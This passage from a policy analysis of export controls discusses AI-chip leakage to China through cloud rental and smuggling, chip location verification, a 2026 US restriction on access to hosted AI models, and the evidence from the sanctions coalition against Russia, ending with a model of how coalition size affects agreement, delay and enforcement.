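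BIS answered a year later, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the requirement still applied to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance merely clarified rules in place since 2023. McGuire disagreed, arguing in Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* that Chinese companies had been buying the chips abroad legally, "very likely at scale", because BIS had never made clear what it was enforcing.

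If McGuire is right, this leakage came from how Washington drafted its own rules, and adding members could not have prevented it. The guidance also lets genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they hold "until further notice", so chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year of confusion can keep running.

Renting chips is harder to control because only data crosses a border. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in a local data centre to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune (2025). According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company had previously signed its rental contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, but as Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian operator asked it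 to register a company in Malaysia instead. At least in this case, stricter enforcement in Singapore moved the paperwork to Malaysia but did not stop the training.

As of January 2026, BIS did not regard cloud computing services as exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). That month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled items and penalise companies that provide such access without a licence. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, and it is not among the three chip bills that Congress reportedly put into its defence bill in December.

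In the meantime BIS controls chip sales through its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Controlling sales avoids the question of whether renting chips is an export, but it works only when someone buys new ones. BIS can also threaten the operators. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned in May 2025 that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken no export rule.

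A host government could check data centres' tenants directly, since it licenses the centres, connects them to the grid and can inspect their accounts. Singapore, Malaysia and the Emirates are not known to have general rules against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Their data centres earn money from these customers, and if only one host turned them away, it would lose business to its neighbours.

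Remote access may well be a larger channel than smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), mostly from Chinese-made chips and from foreign chips that Chinese firms use through the cloud. The 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in the table above would be about a sixth of that total. Epoch's higher smuggling figure is roughly a third of China's computing power by its own estimate, but that estimate leaves out data centres abroad. If ChinaTalk is right, persuading host countries to check data-centre tenants would reduce leakage more than persuading transit countries to check cargo.

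One argument for letting Chinese firms keep renting some chips is that a data centre operator can cut off a customer who turns out to be working for the Chinese military, whereas nobody can switch off a smuggled chip. Chinese firms that cannot rent also have more reason to buy from smugglers or Huawei. The argument is stronger for a government that wants to monitor Chinese AI development than for one that wants to slow it down, and it assumes that operators know who their customers are.

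### Location checks as a substitute for foreign inspectors

If foreign governments won't look for missing chips, the chips might transmit their own location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is based on this idea. It gained support late in 2026. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later the text of the annual defence bill included the act, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

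As drafted, the act would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. The most demanding is signalling, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a digital signature, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could rule out Hong Kong if the reply took less than about 16 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the secret key that signs the messages.

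The chipmakers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says its representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the account.

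Other critics think the bill is too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give Commerce a year to require a security mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman also objects that the text mentions "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, and an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can borrow servers for the day.

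How far the act could replace foreign enforcement would depend on which mechanism Commerce chose. Company statements would add little, because smugglers already make false ones. Inspections would still need the host government's permission. With signals, BIS would need less help from abroad and could learn within days that a chip had moved or stopped transmitting, whereas it now often learns of a diversion years later. But outside the United States, local police would still have to visit the building, question the buyer and seize whatever was left. Signals also don't show who is using a chip, so the chips that the Chinese engineers used in Malaysia would have passed every location check.

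CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* would put more of the burden on private companies. It proposes that Washington certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shippers that report to BIS, with digital waybills that are harder to forge. This could make the first sale safer, but a certified distributor can still sell to a buyer who lies, and the approved shipper's responsibility ends on delivery.

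### Model weights and hosted models

Foreigners can get access to an AI model in two ways. Someone can send them the weights, which gives them a complete copy, or they can query the model while it stays on its developer's servers. Sending the weights resembles selling a chip, and allowing queries resembles renting one out.

The American control of January 2025, which BIS declined to enforce and has since removed, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, so published weights could not have been recalled anyway.

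On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to a running model for the first time. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

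The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the model's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. DW reported that Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

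Whether the order was lawful depends largely on what counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon, but that would more easily justify blocking those answers than blocking every foreigner.

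Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. BIS has previously said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this with reconstructing source code from finished software, which is laborious but possible. BIS does not treat showing finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the mere possibility of distillation seems a weak reason to treat a chatbot's answers as one.

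For allied governments, the breadth of the order matters as much as its legality. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries including China and Russia, but it barred all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. Under the letter's terms, even Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, would have needed a licence.

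The government's later arrangements leave similar doubts. Under a June executive order, developers may give the government up to 30 days to review an advanced model before release. The administration calls this voluntary, and the order says it does not create a licensing requirement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that the framework was still unpublished in October and that outsiders could not tell whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In a longer article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner argues that the Anthropic order made the scheme voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

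No American ally is known to have adopted a matching control on model weights or on access to hosted models. Allies could fit a control on weights into their existing laws more easily than one on access. The EU's dual-use regulation, for example, already treats making listed software or technology available electronically to someone outside the Union as an export, so member states would mainly have to agree on a list entry for weights. Since 2013 the Wassenaar list has covered some tools for creating and delivering "intrusion software", which might give governments a way to restrict particular model outputs.

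A matching control by allies would probably deny China little for now. The leading closed models are American, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already build their own models. Allies could do more by securing the data centres where American firms store weights abroad, and by finding companies that open accounts for Chinese developers who want to distil a model.

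## The coalition against Russia: a test with nearly forty economies

Only a few governments have joined the American controls on China, and most possible transit and host countries have stayed out. The controls on Russia are the best available evidence of what a much broader group can do. Nearly forty economies have restricted exports of chips, electronics and machine tools to Russia since February 2022, and researchers have had more than four years to track the goods.

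### How the coalition formed

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States announced that sending any item on its control list to Russia or Belarus would require a licence, which it would normally refuse. The foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to many foreign-made goods. The United States exempted countries that promised "substantially similar" controls under their own laws, and 37 soon did, as Casey records. Firms in those countries could then deal with their own licensing office instead of an American one. BIS (2023) counted 39 members in this Global Export Control Coalition in September 2023.

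The coalition includes the EU states, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan. India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but did not join the coalition. Unlike in Wassenaar, Russia had no veto in the coalition.

The EU had most of its restrictions in place by mid-March 2022. Its member states adopt each sanctions package unanimously and must renew the measures every six to twelve months. They had agreed on 21 packages by August 2026, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026).

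This speed left Russian buyers little time to stock up, whereas Chinese chipmakers had months of warning before the Dutch and Japanese controls. Some Russian buyers seem to have prepared anyway. Russia's imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands were about $20 million a month in 2021 but reached $63 million that December, according to Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*. They work at the KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, which favours tighter controls.

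The members' rules matched well on items from the American control list but less well on ordinary industrial goods, where the United States did not use the foreign direct product rule to press for alignment. Casey cites a 2022 study by Ricardo Hausmann and colleagues, who found that the EU, the United States or both had restricted more than 35% of all product categories. Only about half of those categories were on both lists, while 31% were restricted only by the EU and 19% only by the United States. In February 2023 BIS revised its lists to bring them closer to its partners'.

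### The common list of high-priority items

The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan also agreed on a much shorter list, the Common High Priority List, of the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. It has 50 entries in six tiers.

| Tier | Goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits: processors, memory chips, amplifiers and others |
| 2 | Parts for wireless communication and satellite navigation, passive electronic components |
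| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment, digital cameras |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts |

The first tier covers chips that Russia cannot make and that relatively few companies produce. BIS gives the highest priority to nine entries, including the four for integrated circuits and one for network equipment.

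Each entry is a six-digit customs code, whereas an ordinary control list describes goods by their technical performance. A customs officer or bank clerk who knows nothing about chips can therefore check an invoice against it. But the codes are broad, and the one for processors and controllers covers those used in washing machines as well as missiles. Many of the parts that reach Russian weapons are civilian. *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Ukraine found Japanese-made electronics in about 90% of the cruise missiles and drones that Russia used in attacks, and that most of these electronics were civilian parts that had passed through third countries.

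### How much Russia still imports

Direct exports from coalition members to Russia collapsed. Sales from Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland, which had been the largest suppliers among them, fell steeply within weeks. Sales from South Korea and Taiwan fell more slowly, and both still reported substantial exports of listed goods until early 2023.

The total that reached Russia from all sources is much harder to establish. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers mostly rely on what other countries report selling to it. Even the KSE Institute's own estimates have varied widely.

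In January 2024 the KSE Institute's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, written with the Yermak-McFaul group of sanctions experts, put Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. In April 2026 Risinger and colleagues calculated from exporters' official statistics that imports of listed goods had fallen much further, to well under half of their pre-war level. Chinese sales brought a partial recovery from late 2022, but total imports stayed down by more than half for an extended period. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

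The KSE Institute revised these estimates in October 2026, after comparing the official statistics with records of individual import transactions. *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) suggests that Russia's imports of listed goods matched or exceeded pre-war levels in 2023 and fell only in 2024. Most of the correction comes from Hong Kong and mainland China. Hong Kong's recorded exports of listed goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the true amount may have roughly doubled. In the electronics tiers, it was three to four times the official figure. The institute estimates that the official statistics miss $5–6 billion of trade from Hong Kong, $6–7 billion from China, and less than $1 billion from coalition members. China's share of the corrected total is 50–70%, depending on the month.

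The coalition had its worst results with chips. Tier 1, which it gave the highest priority, is the only category in which Russia's corrected imports have consistently exceeded pre-war levels.

Still, the controls may have denied Russia more than a comparison with 2021 implies. Russia's arms factories have expanded greatly, so without controls it would presumably have bought far more than before the war. Some of the apparent decline in 2024 may also be due to missing data, because the transaction records available to researchers have been less complete since 2023.

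### What Russia pays

The controls can also raise the prices Russia pays. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) measured this by calculating the price per item for each customs code and month, capping extreme values, and comparing what Russia paid with what others paid.

In 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers about four times what their other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. The premium existed before the war, doubled quickly in 2023, and then rose along with China's share of the trade. The premium on computer-controlled machine tools also settled near 300%. Russia used to buy most of these tools from coalition countries, and they are the only tier of goods in which officially recorded imports have risen since the controls began.

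Measured against the world price, however, the premium on everything Russia bought was below 50% for most of the war. The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. If a Chinese part costs most buyers $1 and Russia $4, while similar parts sell for $3 worldwide, Russia pays 300% more than most buyers of the Chinese part but only 33% more than the world price. Russia also bought some electronics from suppliers outside China at little or no premium.

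I put more weight on the smaller figure as a measure of what the controls cost Russia, since without them it could have bought at roughly world prices. Neither figure is precise. A customs code can cover cheap and expensive versions of a product, so part of the premium may be due to Russia buying better parts than China's other customers do. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the premium.

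### Which routes the goods take

Some of the trade is plainly backfill. In 2021 Russia bought static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, in about equal amounts from coalition countries and China. By 2025 China accounted for 95% of the recorded exports. For parts of radar, transmission and display equipment, China's share rose from 39% to 81%, but the total trade shrank so much that the value of China's sales fell by more than half.

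Diversion seems more common with chips. In the official figures, Hong Kong replaced coalition suppliers of processors and of chips in the catch-all category "other integrated circuits". Hong Kong is a huge re-exporter of chips, and Risinger and Hilgenstock think coalition-made products may still account for most of the chips that reach Russia. They cannot confirm this from trade statistics, because coalition members sell so many chips to Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates for ordinary use that nobody can pick out the few that go on to Russia.

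Smaller suppliers matter for particular goods. The United Arab Emirates provided about 5% of Russia's imports of listed goods in 2023. Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand greatly increased their sales of bearings, optics and other goods in tier 3.B, so Russia's imports in that tier probably fell only slightly.

Central Asia and the Caucasus attracted the most attention early on, because European exports there jumped just as exports to Russia collapsed. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) tested whether the sanctions were responsible. It used monthly data from January 2017 to December 2022 and made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, exports to Russia or its neighbours against exports to the rest of the world, and sanctioned goods against others. The third comparison matters most because other changes, such as many Western firms leaving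 Russia voluntarily and many Russians moving abroad, would not obviously raise Kyrgyz demand for sanctioned goods in particular.

EU and British exports to Russia fell about 80% more steeply for sanctioned goods than for others. Exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, rose by an extra 30%. But these are small economies, and the increase made up for only about 10% of the direct exports Russia lost. That share was rising, and it was much higher for over 200 individual products. The estimate covers all sanctioned goods, including luxury goods, and treats a whole customs code as sanctioned even if the ban covers only some of the products in it, such as champagne but not prosecco.

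Many of these goods probably never reached their declared destination. For example, a lorry leaves Germany with papers for Bishkek but unloads in Russia, so Germany records an export that never appears in Kyrgyzstan's import data. *Economic Sanctions and Intermediated Trade* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that goods lost in transit like this made up around half of the EU's abnormal exports to the region. The Kyrgyz government cannot inspect goods that never arrive, so recruiting it would not stop this trade. The exporting country would have to ban the transit of sensitive goods through Russia or demand proof of delivery.

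Doing so need not cost much. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* identifies Germany and Italy as the main sources of the surge and calls the exports a "rounding error" for both.

Trade through China and Turkey took about two to four months to adjust. Turkish exports to Russia dipped in March and April 2022, then rose to a record. The increase covered all kinds of goods, which makes it harder to tell evasion from ordinary trade. China's additional exports skewed towards sanctioned goods and included many products it had not sold to Russia before.

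### Pressure on resellers

The coalition could not persuade these countries to adopt its controls, so it threatened their companies and banks. Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Announce New Restrictions to 'Starve' Russia of Tech, Financing* (2023) reported that BIS put firms in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan on its Entity List in May 2023. BIS later said it had listed over 200 companies outside Russia for passing on restricted goods. It also advised exporters to get signed assurances from buyers outside the coalition, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *New BIS Best Practice for Preventing Diversion to Russia* (2023).

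The stronger threat came in December 2023, when Executive Order 14114 authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. A secondary sanction punishes someone in a third country for dealing with the target, even if the deal is legal where they live. A bank can't easily reopen under a new name, as a trading company on the Entity List can, and most international banks need access to dollars.

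India is the clearest case of a response. Its sales to Russia of goods in tier 3.A, such as electronic components and cameras, were $1–10 million in an average month of 2023 and reached $69 million in June 2024. In July the deputy US Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to Indian banks to warn them about payments for such goods. Sales still rose to $137 million in August, second only to China's, then fell 95% to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to the threat, and some of it to efforts by both governments to balance their trade. The timing suggests that the threat mattered, although sales did not fall immediately.

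Malaysia's sales of listed goods also fell, from $20 million in August 2024 to less than $1 million in most months of 2025. But Thailand's reached a record $32 million in February 2025, so at least some of the trade may have moved there. The United States also warned Central Asian governments, and trade there changed in response, but only temporarily. A study described in The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* found that flows of some listed goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose again in 2025.

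China has been much harder to influence. The premium Chinese sellers charge Russia did not rise immediately after the executive order, as it might have if they had suddenly faced a much greater risk. *The Dark Side of China's Export Boom* (Brooks, October 2026) described China's exports to Russia as surging, both directly and through Central Asia, though its figures cover all goods, not just listed ones.

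Secondary sanctions therefore seem to work best on countries whose trade with Russia is new, small and easy to give up, and least well on the country that supplies most of the goods. In *China's Support for Russia*, Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) propose that the EU instead use its own trade with China, from which it bought about $560 billion of goods in 2025. The EU would offer China better access to European markets in stages if China verifiably stopped military-relevant sales to Russia, and would impose penalties if it did not. Deryugina and Shepotylo accept that China might retaliate but think the gain in security would be worth it.

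### What more members would add

*Brothers in Arms* allows a rough comparison of the countries that stayed out, based on the narrower sanctions Western governments imposed on Russia in 2014. Chowdhry and colleagues used trade data for 2000–2019 to estimate how much the sanctions raised the cost of trading with Russia in each industry. They then fed those increases into a model of 65 industries and 141 countries or regions, in which buyers switch to the cheapest remaining supplier and prices and wages adjust. The model estimates Russia's loss of welfare, which is roughly the fall in what its people can afford to consume.

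| | Actual coalition | Every country |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of 2014 | 1.44% | 2.49% |
| Complete trade embargo | 8.81% | 15.24% |

The coalition of 2014 caused over half the loss to Russia that the whole world could have caused with the same measures. Adding every other country would have increased Russia's loss by about one percentage point, whereas a complete embargo by the existing members would have increased it by more than seven. For these sanctions at least, restricting more trade would have had far more effect than recruiting more countries.

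Acting together made sanctions only moderately more effective. On average, a country's sanctions hurt Russia 12% more when that country was the last to join the coalition than when it acted alone. The advantage was much larger in the four-supplier example, where outsiders had limited spare capacity.

China would have added the most, raising Russia's loss by 0.32 points, or about 22%, while lowering its own welfare by only 0.024%. Vietnam ranked second at 0.15 points, followed by Belarus at 0.09, South Korea at 0.08, Turkey at 0.07 and Brazil at 0.06. Of these six, only South Korea joined the coalition in 2022. Vietnam's recorded exports of high-priority goods to Russia still fell sharply after the invasion. Many electronics plants there belong to foreign companies, which may have stopped selling on their own initiative.

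These estimates concern sanctions in general, not chips. They also include the effect of Russia's ban on Western food, which the method cannot separate from the effect of the sanctions. The ranking also depends on the model. Chowdhry and colleagues note that an earlier simulation by Mahlstein and others found that Chinese participation would add little to Russia's loss and cost China and the allies considerably more. The estimates also assume that each new member copies the existing measures in full, that no other member leaves as a result, and that the group does not weaken its rules to recruit the newcomer.

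### What carries over to controls on China

Governments probably wouldn't coordinate chip controls on China as quickly as they did controls on Russia. Russia bought a nearly negligible share of the listed goods that coalition members exported, so most members gave up little, and a war in Europe had just given them a common reason to act. The largest makers of chipmaking tools, by contrast, depend heavily on sales to China.

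Russia's small market also explains why backfill was so easy. Russia needs common chips and parts that many firms make, in amounts that are small for Chinese industry. China has no comparable outside supplier of advanced chipmaking equipment or Nvidia's best processors, so backfill should be a smaller problem for those items. A coalition against China would achieve very little by restricting ordinary chips, because China makes huge quantities of them itself.

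The coalition's experience with diversion is much more relevant here. Relatively few companies make tier 1 chips, but Russia still got them, apparently in large part through Hong Kong. Some of the same traders may serve both markets. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it got the chips from Malaysia. These claims don't prove that any chips were delivered, but if the route exists, stricter checks in Malaysia would reduce leakage to both countries.

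AI chips should be somewhat easier to control than missile parts, because a large AI data centre needs thousands of expensive servers from one or two designers, while a missile factory can use cheap components that fit in a suitcase. The same may be true of memory. In October 2026 Russia was short of memory and storage for its data centres and was considering whether to allow parallel imports (imports without the makers' consent) of Samsung and SK hynix products, according to *Russia considers reinstating parallel imports of Samsung, SK Hynix products* (Chen, 2026). But memory was scarce worldwide at the time, so the controls don't fully explain Russia's shortage.

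Official statistics can be a misleading measure of whether export controls are working. A government that relied on them would have concluded that Hong Kong's trade with Russia had halved, when it may have doubled. Any coalition that asks Malaysia or Singapore to stop resales to China will need access to company and customs records, since reported exports could fall just because traders have stopped reporting them.

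China's help would do most to restrict Russia's supply, but China is also the target of the chip controls. Western governments that want Beijing to police its exporters are asking it to enforce export controls on Russia while they tighten controls on China itself. They could offer to relax some chip controls in return, but China would then get some of the technology those controls are meant to deny it.

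## What a larger group costs: vetoes, delay and uneven enforcement

The coalition against Russia grew to 39 members without giving any of them a veto over the others' controls. Governments that want a common list, or shared intelligence and licensing decisions, have to work together more closely, and each new member makes this harder. They have more to negotiate, more of them can block an agreement, and the target can stockpile while they talk. Once they agree, they have to check that every member enforces the rules, and more officials have information that the target wants.

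### How the costs grow

A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the fourth member adds three pairs and the forty-second adds 41. Each pair may have something to settle. The table also shows the effect of two invented probabilities, a 95% chance that each member accepts a given proposal and a 1% chance a year that it leaks something important, whatever the others do.

| Members | Pairs | Chance that all accept | Chance that at most one refuses | Chance of a leak within a year |
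|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 17 | 136 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 42 | 861 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Three governments made the 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment. CoCom had 17 members when it ended, and Wassenaar has 42. A group of six might consist of the original three plus South Korea, Germany and Taiwan.

A proposal that almost any single government would accept therefore usually fails in a group of 42. If members voted once a year and each result were independent of earlier ones, a group of three would take 1.2 years on average to adopt it, compared with 8.6 years for a group of 42.

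The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explain why agreement takes effort even when everyone stands to gain. Each participant hides how much they want the deal, hoping for a larger share of the benefit. If there are only two, a participant who holds out too long loses the deal and is plainly responsible. With a third participant, the group still loses the whole gain if anyone refuses, but each concedes less readily because they feel less responsible for a failure and are less sure that a concession will produce a deal. Buchanan and Tullock think the effort required of each participant rises with the size of the group, "probably at an increasing rate", but their evidence is everyday experience of committees.

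Governments can leave a group, and a veto is worth less to its holder when the others can act without the group. When Russia blocked controls on quantum computers at Wassenaar, many members adopted them anyway. The argument doesn't account for this because it assumes that nobody can leave.

### Why the votes are not independent

Multiplying 0.95 by itself assumes that governments decide independently, but they influence each other and often rely on the same information. If all members always decided the same way, a proposal would pass with probability 0.95 in a group of any size.

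Officials also redraft proposals before anyone votes. Wassenaar's members still agreed on a number of changes in 2025, presumably because their experts had already removed what some members would not accept. The table therefore understates the chance that a group will agree, but a proposal that passes after redrafting may control less than the original would have.

A single persistent opponent can make unanimity unlikely. If 41 members each accept a proposal with probability 0.99, the chance of unanimity is 0.66. Adding one member that accepts with probability 0.10 lowers it to 0.07. That hostile government reduces the chance of agreement much more than the other 41 combined. Russia's vetoes are therefore better evidence against giving a hostile state a vote than against large groups.

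Members can also trade favours, as CoCom's members may have done when they approved each other's exceptions. Such trades produce agreement more often but weaken the controls.

### What a secretariat, a leader or voting would change

If all 42 members of a group deal with each other directly, they need 861 lines of communication. A secretariat that collects members' positions and circulates drafts reduces that to 42. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, predict that governments will centralise more tasks as their number grows. They call their predictions "conjectures" because they reason from the interests of states and do not derive the predictions formally.

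Daugirdas and Linos (2023) studied the legal records of well-known government networks, such as the Basel Committee on banking and the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering, and interviewed a dozen negotiators and staff. Many of these networks began as informal clubs. As they admitted more countries, including some that disagreed with the founders, many also set up or enlarged independent secretariats.

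A leading government can do the same job as a secretariat, with one fewer line of communication because it is a member. It can also change members' minds by offering concessions or applying pressure. If it raises each member's probability of accepting from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of unanimity rises from 0.42 to 0.84 among 17 members and from 0.12 to 0.66 among 42. But the more governments it has to persuade, the more concessions it must make or pressure it must apply.

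Voting has a larger effect on the chance of agreement. Allowing a single refusal nearly doubles the chance of success among 17 members and triples it among 42, and under a two-thirds rule the proposal would almost always pass. Buchanan and Tullock point out that voting also changes how people bargain. Persuading 22 particular governments is harder than persuading any 22 out of 42, because a government that asks too much can be replaced by another when there are 42 to choose from. They give the example of towns where a property owner needs the consent of 80% of the neighbours to depart from the zoning rules, which is far easier to get than the consent of all of them.

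But a majority can harm those it outvotes. Buchanan and Tullock observe that dictatorship would be the best rule if only the effort of deciding mattered. People accept slower rules to protect themselves from decisions that would harm them.

Gilligan (2004) notes in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a district that loses a vote in a national legislature must still obey the law, whereas a state can refuse to sign an agreement, or sign and cheat. If a majority voted to stop all servicing of lithography machines in China and the Dutch government refused, the vote would achieve very little, because engineers from the Dutch company ASML do the servicing. Voting is more useful for decisions that don't depend on one unwilling supplier, such as how to word a technical entry or whether to remove an obsolete item.

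Koremenos and colleagues expect members that contribute more to demand more control, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did. They also expect governments to insist on vetoes when they can't foresee the consequences of a decision. With chip controls, contributions are unequal and consequences are hard to foresee, so the countries that matter most are probably the least willing to give up their vetoes.

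### Delay

Some delay comes from waiting for the slowest member. Suppose each government needs between 3 and 12 months to put an agreed control into law, with any time in that range equally likely. On average, one government takes 7.5 months, the slowest of three takes 9.75, the slowest of 17 takes 11.5, and the slowest of 42 takes 11.8. The first few members therefore add most of the extra delay. This result changes if each member can also reopen the agreement.

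The four-supplier example shows how waiting for another member can weaken controls. A and B together deny the target 68 machines a year, and C would add 24. If A and B delay their controls for a year until C is ready, the target can buy those 68 machines, and C's membership takes almost three years to make up for them. If the target also uses the warning to buy 40 machines that it would otherwise never have got, the loss is 108 machines and recovery takes four and a half years. Chinese chipmakers had four to six months' warning of the Japanese and Dutch controls and used it to buy machines before the controls took effect.

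A and B could avoid most of this loss by acting at once and admitting C later. The loss comes from making everyone wait for the last member to sign, so a large group that lets its members start separately need not be slow. The United States started separately in October 2022, and Rogowsky (2026) points out in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge* that this disrupted its relations with allies, who had not agreed beforehand.

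Larger groups are also slower to update their agreements. Koremenos and colleagues expect larger groups to build in less flexibility, because renegotiation is harder with more parties. They report that commodity agreements among about forty countries are renegotiated much less often than monetary agreements among the seven members of the G7. Slow updates are a serious disadvantage for chip controls, because a designer can release a product just below the threshold within months.

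### Uneven enforcement

If each member independently has a 95% chance of enforcing its rules properly, the chance that at least one does not is 14% in a group of three, 26% in a group of six, 58% in a group of 17 and 88% in a group of 42. A large group will therefore probably contain a weak enforcer.

A country with poor customs checks lets controlled goods through whether or not it is a member. Admitting it makes the problem worse if the other members then stop requiring licences for exports to it, because traders can order controlled goods there with less scrutiny and ship them on.

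Koremenos and colleagues distinguish between the number of countries that affect a problem and the number that belong to the institution dealing with it. Governments can choose only how many belong. Leaving Malaysia out would save a group's members some negotiation, but they would still have to deal with the Malaysian companies that resell chips.

They also cite the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 that collective action becomes harder to enforce as more parties take part. The usual explanation is that each party bears the whole burden of its contribution but receives only a small part of the benefit. This only partly fits export controls, because new members don't dilute the benefit. Denying China a machine protects the Netherlands just as much if it also protects Japan. But a small supplier in a large group may reasonably think that its sales make little difference and that nobody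 will notice them. Its government can then gain from an embargo while its firms quietly ignore it.

Punishing a member that breaks the rules is also difficult. Koremenos and colleagues quote an argument by Downs and Rocke that when one of three states breaks a treaty, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. Under export controls, the other members would have to sell the target the goods they had agreed to deny it. This threat is not very credible, and carrying it out would hurt the members that had kept their word. They would do better to withdraw a benefit from the offender alone, such as licence-free access to their technology.

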